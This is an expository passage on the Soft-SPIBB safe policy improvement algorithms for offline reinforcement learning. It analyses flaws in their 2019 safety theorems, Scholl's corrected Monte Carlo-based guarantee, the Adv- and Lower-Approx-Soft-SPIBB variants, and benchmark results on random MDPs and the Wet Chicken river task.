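A baseline that chooses actions at random can also cause branching, even in a deterministic environment, because each p_j is the probability of a next state multiplied by the probability that the baseline chooses a particular action there. Suppose an action always leads to the same state, where the baseline takes its preferred action 97 per cent of the time and each of three others 1 per cent of the time. The ratio is √0.97 + 3 · √0.01 = 1.28. A deterministic baseline would avoid this source of branching, but its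 dataset would contain nothing about the other actions, so there would be nothing to learn from it.

The assumption can hold if the agent also reaches the next state-action pairs by many other routes, which raises their counts. In the 50/50 example, each successor would need at least 41 more visits from elsewhere to bring the ratio below 1.053.

The condition is usually hardest to meet at the state-action pair that occurs most often in the dataset. No other pair has a smaller error, so any follower with fewer observations pushes the ratio above 1. Suppose the process cannot end at this pair and one follower comes next 10 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.95, the condition then holds only if that follower has more than 43 per cent as many observations as the most frequent pair, even if all the other followers have as many as that pair.

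The assumption is easiest to satisfy when every action leads to a uniformly random state and the baseline also chooses actions uniformly at random, so that all state-action pairs have the same expected count. Even then, some pairs occur more often than others by chance. With 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, the most frequent of the 200 pairs would typically satisfy the assumption only once the dataset had about 130,000 transitions, an average of 650 per pair.

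### The check on random MDPs

The assumption fails in a constructed example but might still hold in ordinary environments, so Scholl tested it on the random MDPs from the 2019 experiments. Because he had the true transition probabilities for these simulated MDPs, he could compute both sides of the inequality exactly and count the pairs at which no permitted κ satisfies it.

At γ = 0.95, the original error function failed at every pair in almost all settings. The exception was the weakest baseline, η = 0.1, with at least 200 trajectories. There the number of failing pairs slowly fell to about 50, a quarter of the total. A weak baseline is close to random and so leaves fewer pairs unseen, which probably explains the difference. (The thesis prints the symbol of the modified error function for this result as well, but the contrast with the next one shows that it means the original.)

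When Scholl set the error of missing pairs to 2, far fewer pairs failed, and the number fell further with stronger baselines and more data. But it never dropped below 30, even with 10,000 trajectories, five times the largest dataset in the 2019 experiments. At γ = 0.7, where κ may be as high as 1.43, at least 10 pairs still failed in every setting.

The counts for the modified function are hard to interpret because the function ranks some errors in the wrong order. In these environments, with δ = 0.05, e_P is about 9.3/√N and drops below 2 only at 22 observations, so a pair that never occurs has a smaller error than one that occurs 21 times. Scholl advises against reading much into the exact numbers. Theorem 2 does not apply if even one pair fails, because its proof bounds the error at each pair by the errors at the pairs that follow. If the bound fails at one pair, the proof no longer establishes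 it for any pair that leads there.

In their 2022 papers, Scholl and colleagues also report that, on the same benchmark, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption at every pair for any discount factor γ above 0.6. They searched only a limited number of settings, so this does not prove that no such combination exists. But lowering γ far enough to satisfy the assumption would change the task, because the agent would hardly take the goal into account. The goal in these environments is typically about ten steps away, and a reward at that distance keeps 60 per cent of its value at γ = 0.95 but 0.6 per cent at γ = 0.6.

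### Hoeffding's inequality and the estimated model

Theorem 1 does not require Assumption 1, but it does require e_Q to bound the error in the baseline's estimated action values. Nadjahi and colleagues derive this bound by applying Hoeffding's inequality as if the estimate for a state-action pair (s, a) were an average of N(s, a) independent observations between −V_max and V_max. A Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the observed returns, can fit this description if the range is wide enough, but the 2019 theorem uses the value computed from the estimated model.

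Suppose an action occurs twice in the dataset, leads to state s′ both times, and is followed by no reward. Eight other trajectories reach s′ from elsewhere and receive a reward of 1 there before ending. The Monte Carlo estimate for the action is 0. The estimated model combines all ten visits to s′, which gives s′ a value of 0.8 and the action a value of 0.95 · 0.8 = 0.76. The model's estimate may well be better because it uses more data, but it is not an average of the two returns that followed the action. The count of 2 therefore does not determine how large its error may be.

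The model's value estimate can also be wrong on average. For example, suppose an action earns 1 and then either returns to the same state or ends the process, with probability 0.5 each. Its true value at γ = 0.95 is 1/(1 − 0.95 · 0.5) = 1.9. With two independent observations, the estimated probability of returning is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The corresponding value estimates are 1, 1.9 and 20, so the expected estimate is 6.2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between an average and its own expected value, so even if it applied here, it would not limit the estimate's distance from the true value.

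Scholl concluded only that he knew of no way to apply the inequality to values from the estimated model. Other bounds for such values exist. For a fixed policy like the baseline, one can sum the expected transition errors e_P at all later pairs, discounted by γ at each step. But this sum depends on the true transition probabilities and on how quickly the errors grow from one pair to the next, which is the problem Assumption 1 was supposed to solve. In both theorems, the difficulty is that the count at one pair gives too little information about errors at later pairs. Monte Carlo estimates avoid this difficulty because each observed return already includes the rewards from later steps.

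Scholl also noticed that V_max is the wrong range. It limits the expected return, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a limit on each individual return, which can be much larger. A small example shows that this can make the printed theorem false:

- In a single state, two actions each earn either +1 or −1 and end the process. The better action earns 0.01 on average and the worse one −0.01, so V_max is 0.01.
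- The baseline chooses each action half the time, and the dataset contains 5,000 observations of each. In about 16 per cent of such datasets, the worse action has the higher observed average.
- With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.045, the budget then allows the 1-step version of Exact-Soft-SPIBB to move almost all the probability to the worse action. The new policy is worse than the baseline by 0.010.
- At γ = 0.95, Theorem 1 allows a loss of only 0.045 · 0.01/0.05 = 0.009, and says that larger losses occur in at most 5 per cent of datasets.

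Using the upper limit R_max/(1 − γ) = 20 for V_max removes the contradiction, but the theorem then allows a loss of 18, far more than any policy could lose here.

### The 1-step versions lose their support

Only the 1-step versions were meant to meet the conditions of Theorem 1. They choose a policy that is advantageous under the action values from the estimated model, but the error bound is unproven for those values.

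Replacing the estimated model's values with Monte Carlo estimates in the theorem does not automatically make it cover the 1-step versions, because a policy can be advantageous under one set of estimates and not under the other. In the example with ten visits to s′, suppose the only alternative to the action is worth 0.5 under both estimates. The 1-step version would move probability toward the action, because the action's value is 0.76 in the estimated model. Under the Monte Carlo estimate of 0, the same change makes the policy worse than the baseline. The 2022 papers therefore repair the guarantee by changing the algorithm as well as the theorem.

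### Lost proofs and actual losses

Scholl and colleagues conclude that both Soft-SPIBB algorithms are "not provably safe". They showed only that neither published theorem proves the algorithms safe. They did not rule out another proof or show that the algorithms produce bad policies.

Theorem 2 is conditional on Assumption 1, so the counterexample does not contradict it. But users cannot rely on the theorem, because the assumption usually fails. They cannot simply use a larger κ either, because the proof requires κγ to be below 1. With the ratio of 1.41 from the 50/50 example and γ = 0.95, κγ would be 1.34. Without a permitted κ, the theorem gives no testable limit on the loss.

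The counterexample also cannot produce an unsafe policy, because every state has at most one action and the new policy is therefore always identical to the baseline. Even the larger errors at the successors need not make the estimate at state 0 unreliable. Each successor's value is estimated from 50 observations instead of 100, but the two errors are independent and partly cancel, so their average is about as accurate as an average of 100 observations. Assumption 1 adds the errors as if they all had the same sign.

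That pessimism is reasonable for a trained policy. If several actions are available in each successor state, training tends to favour those whose estimates are too high, and the errors then do point in the same direction. A less pessimistic proof would have to account for this selection, because the lemma behind Theorem 2 concerns the trained policy and not just the baseline.

None of these publications reports a Soft-SPIBB run that lost more than the 2019 theorems allow. This is weak evidence for the theorems, because at the tuned setting of ε = 2, Theorem 1 allows a loss far greater than any policy could suffer. Scholl and colleagues later tested safety bounds at stricter settings, but only for algorithms they considered provably safe, which excluded the original Soft-SPIBB. Π_b-SPIBB keeps its guarantee because its proof uses neither Assumption 1 nor e_Q.

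## The corrected guarantee and the algorithm that satisfies it

Scholl repaired the first of the two 2019 theorems, which covers policies that are both constrained and advantageous. The repair makes three changes:

- Monte Carlo estimates of the baseline's action values replace the values from the estimated model.
- G_max, a bound on the absolute value of any single return, replaces V_max, which bounds only the expected return.
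- The advantageous condition now refers to the Monte Carlo estimates.

Scholl proved the corrected theorem in his thesis. He and his colleagues stated it without proof in their shorter 2022 paper and gave the full proof in the longer one. The original Soft-SPIBB algorithms do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the correction also includes a new algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB.

### Estimating the baseline's values from observed returns

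The Monte Carlo estimate for a pair (s, a) is an average of observed returns:

Q̂_D(s, a) = (1/n) · Σ_i G_i

Here G₁, …, G_n are the discounted sums of rewards that followed n occurrences of the pair (s, a). Each has expected value Q^π_b(s, a), because the agent took action a in state s and then followed the baseline. The dataset must therefore contain the baseline's trajectories, with their steps in order. The estimated model, by contrast, can be built from single transitions recorded under any policy.

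Scholl's lemma concerns the error of these averages. If the n returns for each pair are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every pair,

|Q^π_b(s, a) − Q̂_D(s, a)| ≤ e_Q(s, a) · G_max

The error function e_Q is the one from 2019, with n as its count. The proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale each return to X = (G + G_max) / (2G_max), which lies between 0 and 1. An error of e_Q · G_max in the average return corresponds to an error of e_Q/2 in the average of X.
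2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²).
3. Setting t = e_Q/2 makes this probability δ/(|S||A|) for one pair.
4. There are |S||A| pairs, so the probability that the bound fails at any of them is at most δ.

Step 4 adds up probabilities, which is valid even if the returns of different pairs overlap. Only the returns for the same pair have to be independent. (The longer 2022 paper misprints Hoeffding's inequality with sums in place of averages, but its proof uses averages.)

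R_max/(1 − γ) is always a valid choice for G_max, but a smaller value often works. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the width of the range of returns, so G_max can be half the difference between the largest and smallest possible return. In the random MDPs, returns lie between 0 and 1, so G_max can be ½. Scholl gets the same value by shifting the rewards so that the returns are centred on zero.

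Replacing V_max with G_max removes the contradiction in the earlier example with rewards of +1 and −1. G_max is 1 in that example, so the corrected theorem allows a loss of 0.9. This bound is correct but uninformative, because no policy in the example can be worse than the baseline by more than 0.01.

### The theorem and its proof

A policy is advantageous under the Monte Carlo estimates if, in every state s,

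Σ_a Q̂_D(s, a) · (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) ≥ 0

The corrected theorem covers any policy π that meets this condition and is constrained under e_Q. If the returns for each pair are independent, then

Pr( V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max/(1 − γ) for every state s ) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof follows the 2019 argument, which uses the value-difference identity to split the difference between the two policies into an estimated gain and an error. It departs from that argument at three points:

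1. The split uses the Monte Carlo estimates, Q^π_b = Q̂_D + (Q^π_b − Q̂_D), instead of the estimated model's values.
2. The lemma and the budget together limit the error to εG_max per visit, where the 2019 proof had εV_max. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total error is at most εG_max/(1 − γ).
3. The estimated gain cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous under the same estimates that the split uses. The proof can therefore drop it.

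A state-action pair that never occurs in the dataset has no Monte Carlo estimate, but it contributes nothing to either part because the policy keeps the baseline's probability for that pair.

The guaranteed margin shrinks to zero as ε does, but the theorem never guarantees an improvement. Scholl points out that it could not do so in general, because it also covers baselines that are already optimal.

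The proof drops the whole estimated gain, although a user can compute part of it. An agent that starts in s visits s at least once, so d^π(s | s) is at least 1. Scholl therefore adds the estimated gain in the starting state to the bound:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max/(1 − γ) + Σ_a Q̂_D(s, a) · (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s))

Using the gains in other states would require a lower bound on how often the new policy visits them, and this frequency depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

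### Any number of iterations

The lemma is the only probabilistic step in the proof, and it involves the baseline and the dataset but no new policy. If the lemma's bound holds for a dataset, the theorem's guarantee holds for every policy that meets the two conditions, however it was found. The algorithm can therefore run any number of improvement steps, provided that the final policy meets both conditions. A user can also train policies with several values of ε and choose between them afterwards, because the lemma does not depend on ε.

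The search can still use the estimated model's values to choose among the permitted policies. Errors in those values cannot invalidate the guarantee, because only the Monte Carlo estimates determine which policies are advantageous.

The two-state example used for the 2019 theorems shows the benefit of repeated improvement. Exiting from state 1 is worth 0.5 there, while entering state 2 is worth only 0.19 under the baseline, which usually chooses the bad action in state 2. With unlimited data, the errors vanish and the budget no longer restricts the policy:

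| Policy | Probability of entering | Probability of the good action | Value of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.345 |
| After one improvement step | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After repeated steps, with the advantageous condition | 0.5 | 1 | 0.725 |
| After repeated steps, without the condition | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

After the first step, the advantageous condition lets the policy raise its probability of entering back to the baseline's, but no higher, because the baseline's returns after entering are poor. The condition therefore causes a loss of 0.225 in this example, and no amount of data reduces it.

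### Which returns are independent

Two returns from the same trajectory usually overlap. If a pair occurs at step t and again h steps later, then

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{h−1}r_{t+h−1} + γ^h G_{t+h}

The earlier return includes the later one, multiplied by γ^h. Scholl considers the extreme case of a pair that occurs many times in a row, where each return has a correlation of γ with the next. At γ = 0.95, the average of 1,000 such returns is about as accurate as an average of 26 independent ones, so an error function that used the full count of 1,000 would be about six times too small.

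If the data consist of separate episodes that each start afresh, Scholl's proposed solution is to use at most one return per pair from each episode. If a pair occurs three times in each of 200 episodes, the estimate uses 200 returns instead of 600, and e_Q is 1.7 times as large.

The choice of occurrence also matters, although Scholl does not discuss it. Using the first occurrence is safe because picking it requires no knowledge of what happens later, but using the last can bias the estimate. In the earlier example, an action earns 1 and then either returns to the same state or ends the process, with equal probability. Its true value is 1.9, but the return from its last occurrence in an episode is always 1.

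A continuous record, such as a log from a machine that never restarts, has no separate episodes. For this case, section 3.2.4 of Scholl's thesis proposes spacing the returns:

1. Choose the largest correlation to tolerate.
2. Go through the occurrences of a pair in order and keep the first return.
3. Keep a later return only if γ^h is at most the chosen limit, where h is the number of steps since the last return kept.

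With γ = 0.95 and a limit of 0.01, the kept returns must be at least 90 steps apart. The rule keeps 12 returns from 1,000 consecutive occurrences, even though the data are roughly equivalent to 26 independent returns. Scholl does not recommend the rule in general because it discards information, but he advises considering it when a user wants to rely on the theorem. He tested the limit of 0.01 together with a tighter error function in a simulated river with 25 states. The resulting policies stayed closer to the baseline but did not perform substantially worse.

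Spaced returns are still slightly correlated, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Scholl suggests two exact remedies for future work. One is to replace Hoeffding's inequality with a version for dependent observations. The other is to make the samples independent, which introduces a small bias, and add that bias to the error bound. For instance, one could cut off each return before the next begins. Cutting it off after 90 steps changes it by at most 1 per cent of R_max/(1 − γ).

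### Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB

The simplest algorithm that satisfies the theorem takes one step, maximising the Monte Carlo values instead of the estimated model's values within the budget. One step is usually not enough, but Scholl saw no clear way to take more without losing the advantageous property.

He therefore kept the improvement step of the original algorithms, with e_Q as the error function in the budget, and added the advantageous condition as a second constraint in every state. The baseline satisfies both constraints, so a solution always exists. The model's values change between iterations as the policy improves, while the Monte Carlo estimates stay the same.

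Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the greedy version. It works like Approx-Soft-SPIBB, but besides the remaining budget it keeps a second account, B, which equals the left-hand side of the advantageous condition and starts at zero. Moving an amount m from action a⁻ to action a⁺ changes this account by

m · (Q̂_D(s, a⁺) − Q̂_D(s, a⁻))

If the change is positive or zero, the algorithm makes the same move as before. If it is negative, the algorithm reduces m so that B does not fall below zero. Moves that look good under the Monte Carlo estimates increase B, which allows later moves to decrease it.

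Scholl claims that the resulting policy always satisfies both conditions, but the procedure printed in his thesis can exceed the budget. It calculates only once how much probability a⁻ may lose, and does not lower this limit after the first recipient has used part of the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1, a⁻ has an error of 0.1 and a probability of at least 0.5, and two recipients have errors of 0.2 and 0.05, in that order. If the advantageous condition does not restrict the moves, the procedure moves 0.25 to each recipient and uses 0.1125 in total, which exceeds the budget. The total always stays below 1.5ε, so the printed procedure still has a guarantee with a margin 1.5 times as large. Recalculating the limit after every move restores the original margin.

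The printed procedure also lacks the test that Nadjahi and colleagues used to prevent their greedy algorithm from cycling. Adding the test does not affect the guarantee, because the test selects between two sets of probabilities in each state that both satisfy the conditions, and the conditions apply to each state separately.

The exact version, Adv-Exact-Soft-SPIBB, adds the advantageous condition to the linear program of Exact-Soft-SPIBB as a linear inequality. In theory, it finds the best permitted probabilities in every improvement step, but Scholl and colleagues left both exact algorithms out of their published tests because of numerical problems. Scholl saw these problems with every solver he tried and attributed them to an ill-conditioned matrix, for which small rounding errors can cause large errors in the solution. The exact algorithms also took about ten times as long as the others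 on average. When they ran without numerical problems, their policies performed about as well as those of the greedy versions.

### The four-action state with the added condition

In the four-action state used earlier, the estimated model gave the actions values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the Monte Carlo estimates are 1, 2, 3 and 1.5, which differ only for a₄. The model may overestimate the value of a₄, or the improved policy may make better use of the states a₄ leads to. The errors are still 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, and the budget is 0.105.

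| Policy | π(a₁), π(a₂), π(a₃), π(a₄) | Average in the model | Average under Monte Carlo estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.10 |
| Best within the budget | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.95 |
| Best within the budget and advantageous | 0.1, 0.085, 0.405, 0.41 | 3.125 | 2.10 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 0, 0.3175, 0.318, 0.3645 | 3.05 | 2.14 |

The earlier best policy moved 0.3 probability from a₂ to a₄. The new condition forbids this because it lowers the average by 0.15 under the Monte Carlo estimates. The best permitted policy moves 0.21 from a₂ to a₄, which lowers the average by 0.105 under the same estimates, and offsets this by moving another 0.105 from a₂ to a₃. The two moves together use the whole budget.

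The condition reduces the best possible average in the model by only 0.075, and the policy still doubles the probability of a₄, an action whose observed returns are below the baseline's average. The condition applies to the state as a whole, so a gain from one action can offset an apparent loss from another.

The greedy algorithm makes four moves:

| From | To | Probability moved | Budget left | Account B |
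|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₄ | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| a₂ | a₄ | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| a₂ | a₃ | 0.0225 | 0.0023 | 0.0425 |
| a₃ | a₄ | 0.0045 | 0.0002 | 0.0358 |

The added condition never restricts a transfer here. Because a₁ has the lowest value under both sets of estimates, the first transfer creates enough slack in the condition for the later ones. The algorithm therefore ends at the same policy as it would without the condition.

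The order of the moves can affect the result. If the Monte Carlo estimate for a₁ were 1.5 instead of 1, the first transfer would earn no credit, so the algorithm could not move any probability from a₂ to a₄. It would then earn credit by moving probability from a₂ to a₃, but it would not go back to the transfer it had skipped. Its average in the model would fall to 2.99, while the best permitted policy would still reach 3.125.

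## Charging only for added probability: the Lower variant and the 2022 benchmarks

Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB gets its guarantee by adding a restriction to Soft-SPIBB. In his thesis, Scholl also tried the opposite and removed part of the original restriction. The result, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

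Σ_a e(s, a) · max(0, π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) ≤ ε

Reducing an action's probability costs nothing, however few observations the action has. The idea comes from Π_≤b-SPIBB, which likewise limits only increases.

Π_≤b-SPIBB is a special case of the new constraint, though not of the original Soft-SPIBB constraint. It results from setting the error function to infinity below the cutoff and to ε everywhere else. The increases in probability in a state add up to at most 1, so changes among the well-sampled actions never exceed the budget.

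### What the relaxed budget changes

If all actions in a state have the same error, every policy change uses half as much of the budget as before, because total increases in probability equal total decreases. Half the budget then permits the same policies. If the errors differ, the budget needed to move a given amount of probability depends only on the error of the action that gains it. In the four-action state used earlier, moving probability from a₁ to a₄ uses a third as much of the budget as under the original constraint, because the large error of a₁ no longer counts. Moving it from a₂ to a₄ uses 71 per cent as much.

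The greedy procedure needs only small changes. An action may now lose all its probability, a recipient may use the whole remaining budget instead of half, and only the recipient's error is deducted from the budget. These changes also remove most of the weaknesses of Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Taking probability from the worst action first no longer uses up the budget on that action's error. The ratio used to select the recipient divides the gain in Q by the recipient's error alone, so it is now the true gain per unit of budget.

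| Algorithm | Budget ε | π(a₁), π(a₂), π(a₃), π(a₄) | Average estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-Soft-SPIBB | 0.105 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.20 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 0.105 | 0, 0.34, 0.282, 0.378 | 3.04 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 0.0525 | 0, 0.29, 0.3, 0.41 | 3.12 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 0.105 | 0, 0.08, 0.3, 0.62 | 3.54 |

With half the budget, the Lower variant uses 0.025 to move all of a₁'s probability to a₄ and the remaining 0.0275 to move 0.11 from a₂ to a₄. The resulting average of 3.12 is the best its constraint allows and is higher than the 3.04 that Approx-Soft-SPIBB reaches with the full budget.

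The greedy procedure can still miss the best policy. If a₂ had 400 observations instead of 100, the procedure would first move a₁'s probability to a₂ and then move part of it to a₄, and both moves would count against the limit on policy change. Its average would be 3.08 instead of 3.12. Approx-Soft-SPIBB lost much more from the same change in the data.

### Why the corrected proof does not cover it

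The corrected theorem bounds the error in the estimated gain by multiplying the size of each change in probability, up or down, by the error at that state-action pair, then summing the results. The Lower variant limits only the terms for increases in probability. If an uncertain action is better than its estimate, dropping it loses value, but the budget does not include the error in that estimate.

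Suppose that a₁ in the four-action state is really worth 7 instead of 1, and that the other three estimates are correct. The baseline's true average is then 3.2, and the Lower policy's is 3.12. The Lower policy does worse because it dropped a₁ based on four observations. The exact soft policy doesn't change a₁'s probability and would average 3.8.

The missing part of the sum is bounded if every action in the state occurs in the dataset. If the largest error in the state is r times the smallest, the total increase in probability is at most ε divided by the smallest error. The total decrease is the same amount, so the uncounted errors add at most rε. An algorithm that combined the Lower constraint with the advantageous condition would therefore still have a guarantee, but its margin could be 1 + r times as large. If one action has 46 times as many observations as another, r is about 6.8. If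 an action never occurs, its error is infinite and the argument gives no bound, yet the constraint still allows dropping that action.

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB also lacks the advantageous condition, so the theorem would not cover it even with the full budget. Scholl notes that the change does not sacrifice any guarantee, because Approx-Soft-SPIBB did not have one.

There are still reasons to expect the heuristic to work. An action can lose no more than the probability the baseline gave it, and a sensible baseline gives little to bad actions. But an overestimated action can gain nearly all the probability in a state, so overestimation is the more dangerous error, and the Lower variant still limits how much probability an action can gain.

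### Penalising values or restricting policies

Scholl and colleagues compared the new algorithms with earlier methods, which they divided into two classes. One class lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions and then looks for a good policy as usual. The other leaves the values alone and restricts which policies the algorithm may choose. All versions of SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB belong to the second class.

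Three algorithms in the comparison penalise values. One is RaMDP, with its reward penalty for rarely tried actions. The other two were not in the 2019 experiments:

- R-MIN gives every pair with at most N∧ observations the lowest possible value, R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the lowest reward. Scholl made it by inverting R-MAX, an exploration algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that gives rarely tried pairs the highest possible value. R-MIN applies the rule in every round of policy evaluation, so pairs that tend to lead to uncertain ones lose value as well.
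- DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration), which Schneegass and co-authors published in 2010, estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of its square root: Q_u(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ξ · √Var Q(s, a).

DUIPI computes the variance together with the action values, by repeating the update

Var Q(s, a) ≈ Σ_s′ [ γ² P̂(s′ | s, a)² · Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′)² Var Q(s′, a′) + (R̂(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))² · Var P̂(s′ | s, a) + P̂(s′ | s, a)² · Var R̂(s, a, s′) ]

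The first term carries over the uncertainty at later pairs, and the other two add the uncertainty in the transition probabilities and the reward at the current pair. DUIPI therefore accounts for later errors, which a count at a single pair misses. It does so only approximately, because it linearises the update and ignores correlations between the estimates. (The longer 2022 paper prints the last two coefficients without their squares, although the general rule it starts from has them.)

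In Scholl's tests, the original DUIPI sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the dataset. He therefore set the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible. This improved the results considerably, and he used only this version in the comparison.

The four-action state shows how the two classes differ. Suppose an algorithm subtracts k times the error from each value and then picks the best action, as RaMDP would for a single decision. It always picks a₄ when k is below about 13.3 and a₂ when k is above that. No value of k gives a mixture, and the algorithm doesn't use the baseline's probabilities. A restricting algorithm like Soft-SPIBB moves away from the baseline gradually.

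Scholl and colleagues also classify two older methods, HCPI and Robust MDP, as restricting algorithms, but did not test them because they had performed poorly before. Robust MDP fits this category less well because its worst-case evaluation lowers the values of uncertain actions.

### The Wet Chicken river

The comparison uses two tasks. One is the set of random MDPs from the 2019 experiments, with the added second goal and the strongest baseline, η = 0.9. The other is Wet Chicken, in which a boat on a river should stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it.

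The river is a grid of 25 positions (x, y), with x and y from 0 to 4 and the waterfall at x = 5. The reward per step rises towards the waterfall, up to 4. A boat that goes over the waterfall starts again at (0, 0), the far end of the river. The task never ends, so each dataset is one long trajectory.

At each step the boat can drift, paddle back at half or full strength (which shifts x by −1 or −2), or move one lane to the left or right. The current then adds v = 3y/5 to x, and turbulence adds a random amount between −b and b, where b = 3.5 − v. The current is zero on one side of the river and grows stronger toward the other, while the turbulence weakens. The simulation rounds the result to a whole position.

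The baseline is a simple rule that Scholl devised without using the transition probabilities. It heads for (2, 2), in the middle of the river, and paddles back at full strength once there. In 10 per cent of steps, it picks one of the five actions at random instead. It therefore takes its preferred action 92 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent of the time, so for each state the dataset contains about 46 times as many observations of the preferred action as of any other.

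The best policy is similar but steers for (3, 3). Judging from the formulas, this is because a boat that paddles back at (3, 3) reaches a position between 1.1 and 4.5 before rounding, which is as close to the waterfall as it can get without risking a fall in that step. Paddling back at (2, 2) is also safe, but it leads to a position between −1.1 and 3.5, which is further away than necessary.

Because the transition probabilities are known, Scholl and colleagues could calculate each policy's performance exactly. At γ = 0.95, the baseline scores 29.8, a uniformly random policy 20.7 and the best policy 43.1. This puts the baseline about 41 per cent of the way from random to optimal, compared with a nominal 90 per cent for the random MDPs. A learning algorithm has more to gain on the river, but it can also do much worse than the baseline. Scholl sampled a million deterministic policies at random,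 and most scored at the low end of a range from about 3 to almost 42. In a random MDP, the scores of such policies were spread symmetrically.

### How the settings were chosen

Scholl tuned every algorithm except Basic RL on the same tasks that he used for the comparison. For each candidate setting he plotted the distribution of scores over more than 10,000 runs. He looked first at how often the policy did worse than the baseline and then at how much it improved. These are the settings he and his colleagues report:

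| Algorithm | Setting | Random MDPs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 2 | 1 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 1 | 0.5 |
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB | N∧ | 10 | 7 |
| RaMDP | κ | 0.05 | 2 |
| DUIPI | ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R-MIN | N∧ | 3 | 3 |

On both tasks, the best ε for the Lower variant was half the best ε for Approx-Soft-SPIBB, as expected if errors within a state were roughly equal. The agreement is only approximate, because the candidate values of ε were about a factor of two apart. All the Soft-SPIBB algorithms used e_Q with δ = 1, so ε was only a tuning parameter, as in the 2018 test.

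The thesis gives two values of ε for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on the random MDPs. Its text selects ε = 1 and rejects ε = 2 as too risky with 10 or 20 trajectories, but its appendix and both 2022 papers list 2. The small difference between this algorithm and Approx-Soft-SPIBB may depend on which value Scholl used.

Each setting had so many runs that luck in choosing the settings probably had little effect on the ranking. The need for a simulator to do such tuning is a larger problem, as in the helicopter experiment. The best ε changed by a factor of two between the tasks, while RaMDP's best κ changed by a factor of 40, partly because the river has larger rewards. The best κ on the random MDPs, 0.05, is also about 17 times the 0.003 that Laroche and colleagues had found best, so RaMDP's results in the two studies may not be directly comparable.

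### Results on the two tasks

Scholl and colleagues ran each algorithm 10,000 times, so the 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst 100 runs. They plotted the results against dataset size. Within the SPIBB family, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best on both tasks, in the mean and in the 1%-CVaR. Approx-Soft-SPIBB came second, slightly ahead of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and the two hard-cutoff algorithms came last. On the random MDPs, Π_≤b-SPIBB was safer than Π_b-SPIBB.

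The order of the middle two is less certain on the river task. The shorter 2022 paper and the thesis list Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB before Approx-Soft-SPIBB for the 1%-CVaR there, while the longer paper gives the opposite order for both tasks. The added advantageous condition evidently did little harm to performance at these settings.

The thesis also included the simplest algorithm that the corrected theorem covers, which takes one improvement step using Monte Carlo values. On the random MDPs, its 1%-CVaR was the lowest of the family and never rose above the baseline. On the river, its mean was one of the lowest. Repeated improvement steps raise performance much more than the advantageous condition lowers it.

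Across both classes, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, mean | RaMDP and DUIPI, except on the smallest datasets | The two hard-cutoff algorithms; R-MIN on the smallest datasets |
| Random MDPs, 1%-CVaR | Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB below about 100 trajectories, DUIPI above | Basic RL |
| River, mean | RaMDP | Basic RL and DUIPI; R-MIN with little data |
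| River, 1%-CVaR | Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Basic RL |

Scholl and colleagues conclude that algorithms that penalise values tend to have a better mean, while those that restrict the policy do better in their worst runs, especially when data are scarce. They attribute the better worst runs to restricting algorithms falling back on the baseline. The conclusion about means is less general than it sounds, because only RaMDP had a leading mean on both tasks.

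DUIPI does not fit the pattern on either task. On the random MDPs, its worst runs were poor with fewer than 100 trajectories but better than every other algorithm's with more. On the river, its mean was among the lowest, probably because it estimated the variances badly, yet the thesis groups its performance in the worst runs with that of the SPIBB family. How well an algorithm estimates uncertainty may matter as much as whether it uses the estimate as a penalty or as a restriction.

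Sampling error does not explain the main differences. On the random MDPs, with performance scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 the optimum, Scholl calculated standard errors below 0.001 for the mean and between 0.003 and 0.006 for the 1%-CVaR. On the river, the standard errors were below 0.1 for the mean, and for the 1%-CVaR they were almost always below 0.2 for the SPIBB family but up to 0.7 for the other algorithms.

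The second goal in the random MDPs could have favoured the Lower variant's looser rule. Scholl also replaced this goal with a trap with a reward of −1, and reports extremely similar results but does not show them. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the second goal.

The Lower variant may have done better than Approx-Soft-SPIBB because its constraint is relaxed, or because the greedy procedure solves the relaxed problem more accurately, as it does in the four-action state. Comparing exact versions of both algorithms would separate the two explanations, but the published tests include only greedy ones. The constraint probably matters more, since the exact and greedy forms of the other Soft-SPIBB algorithms performed about equally well.

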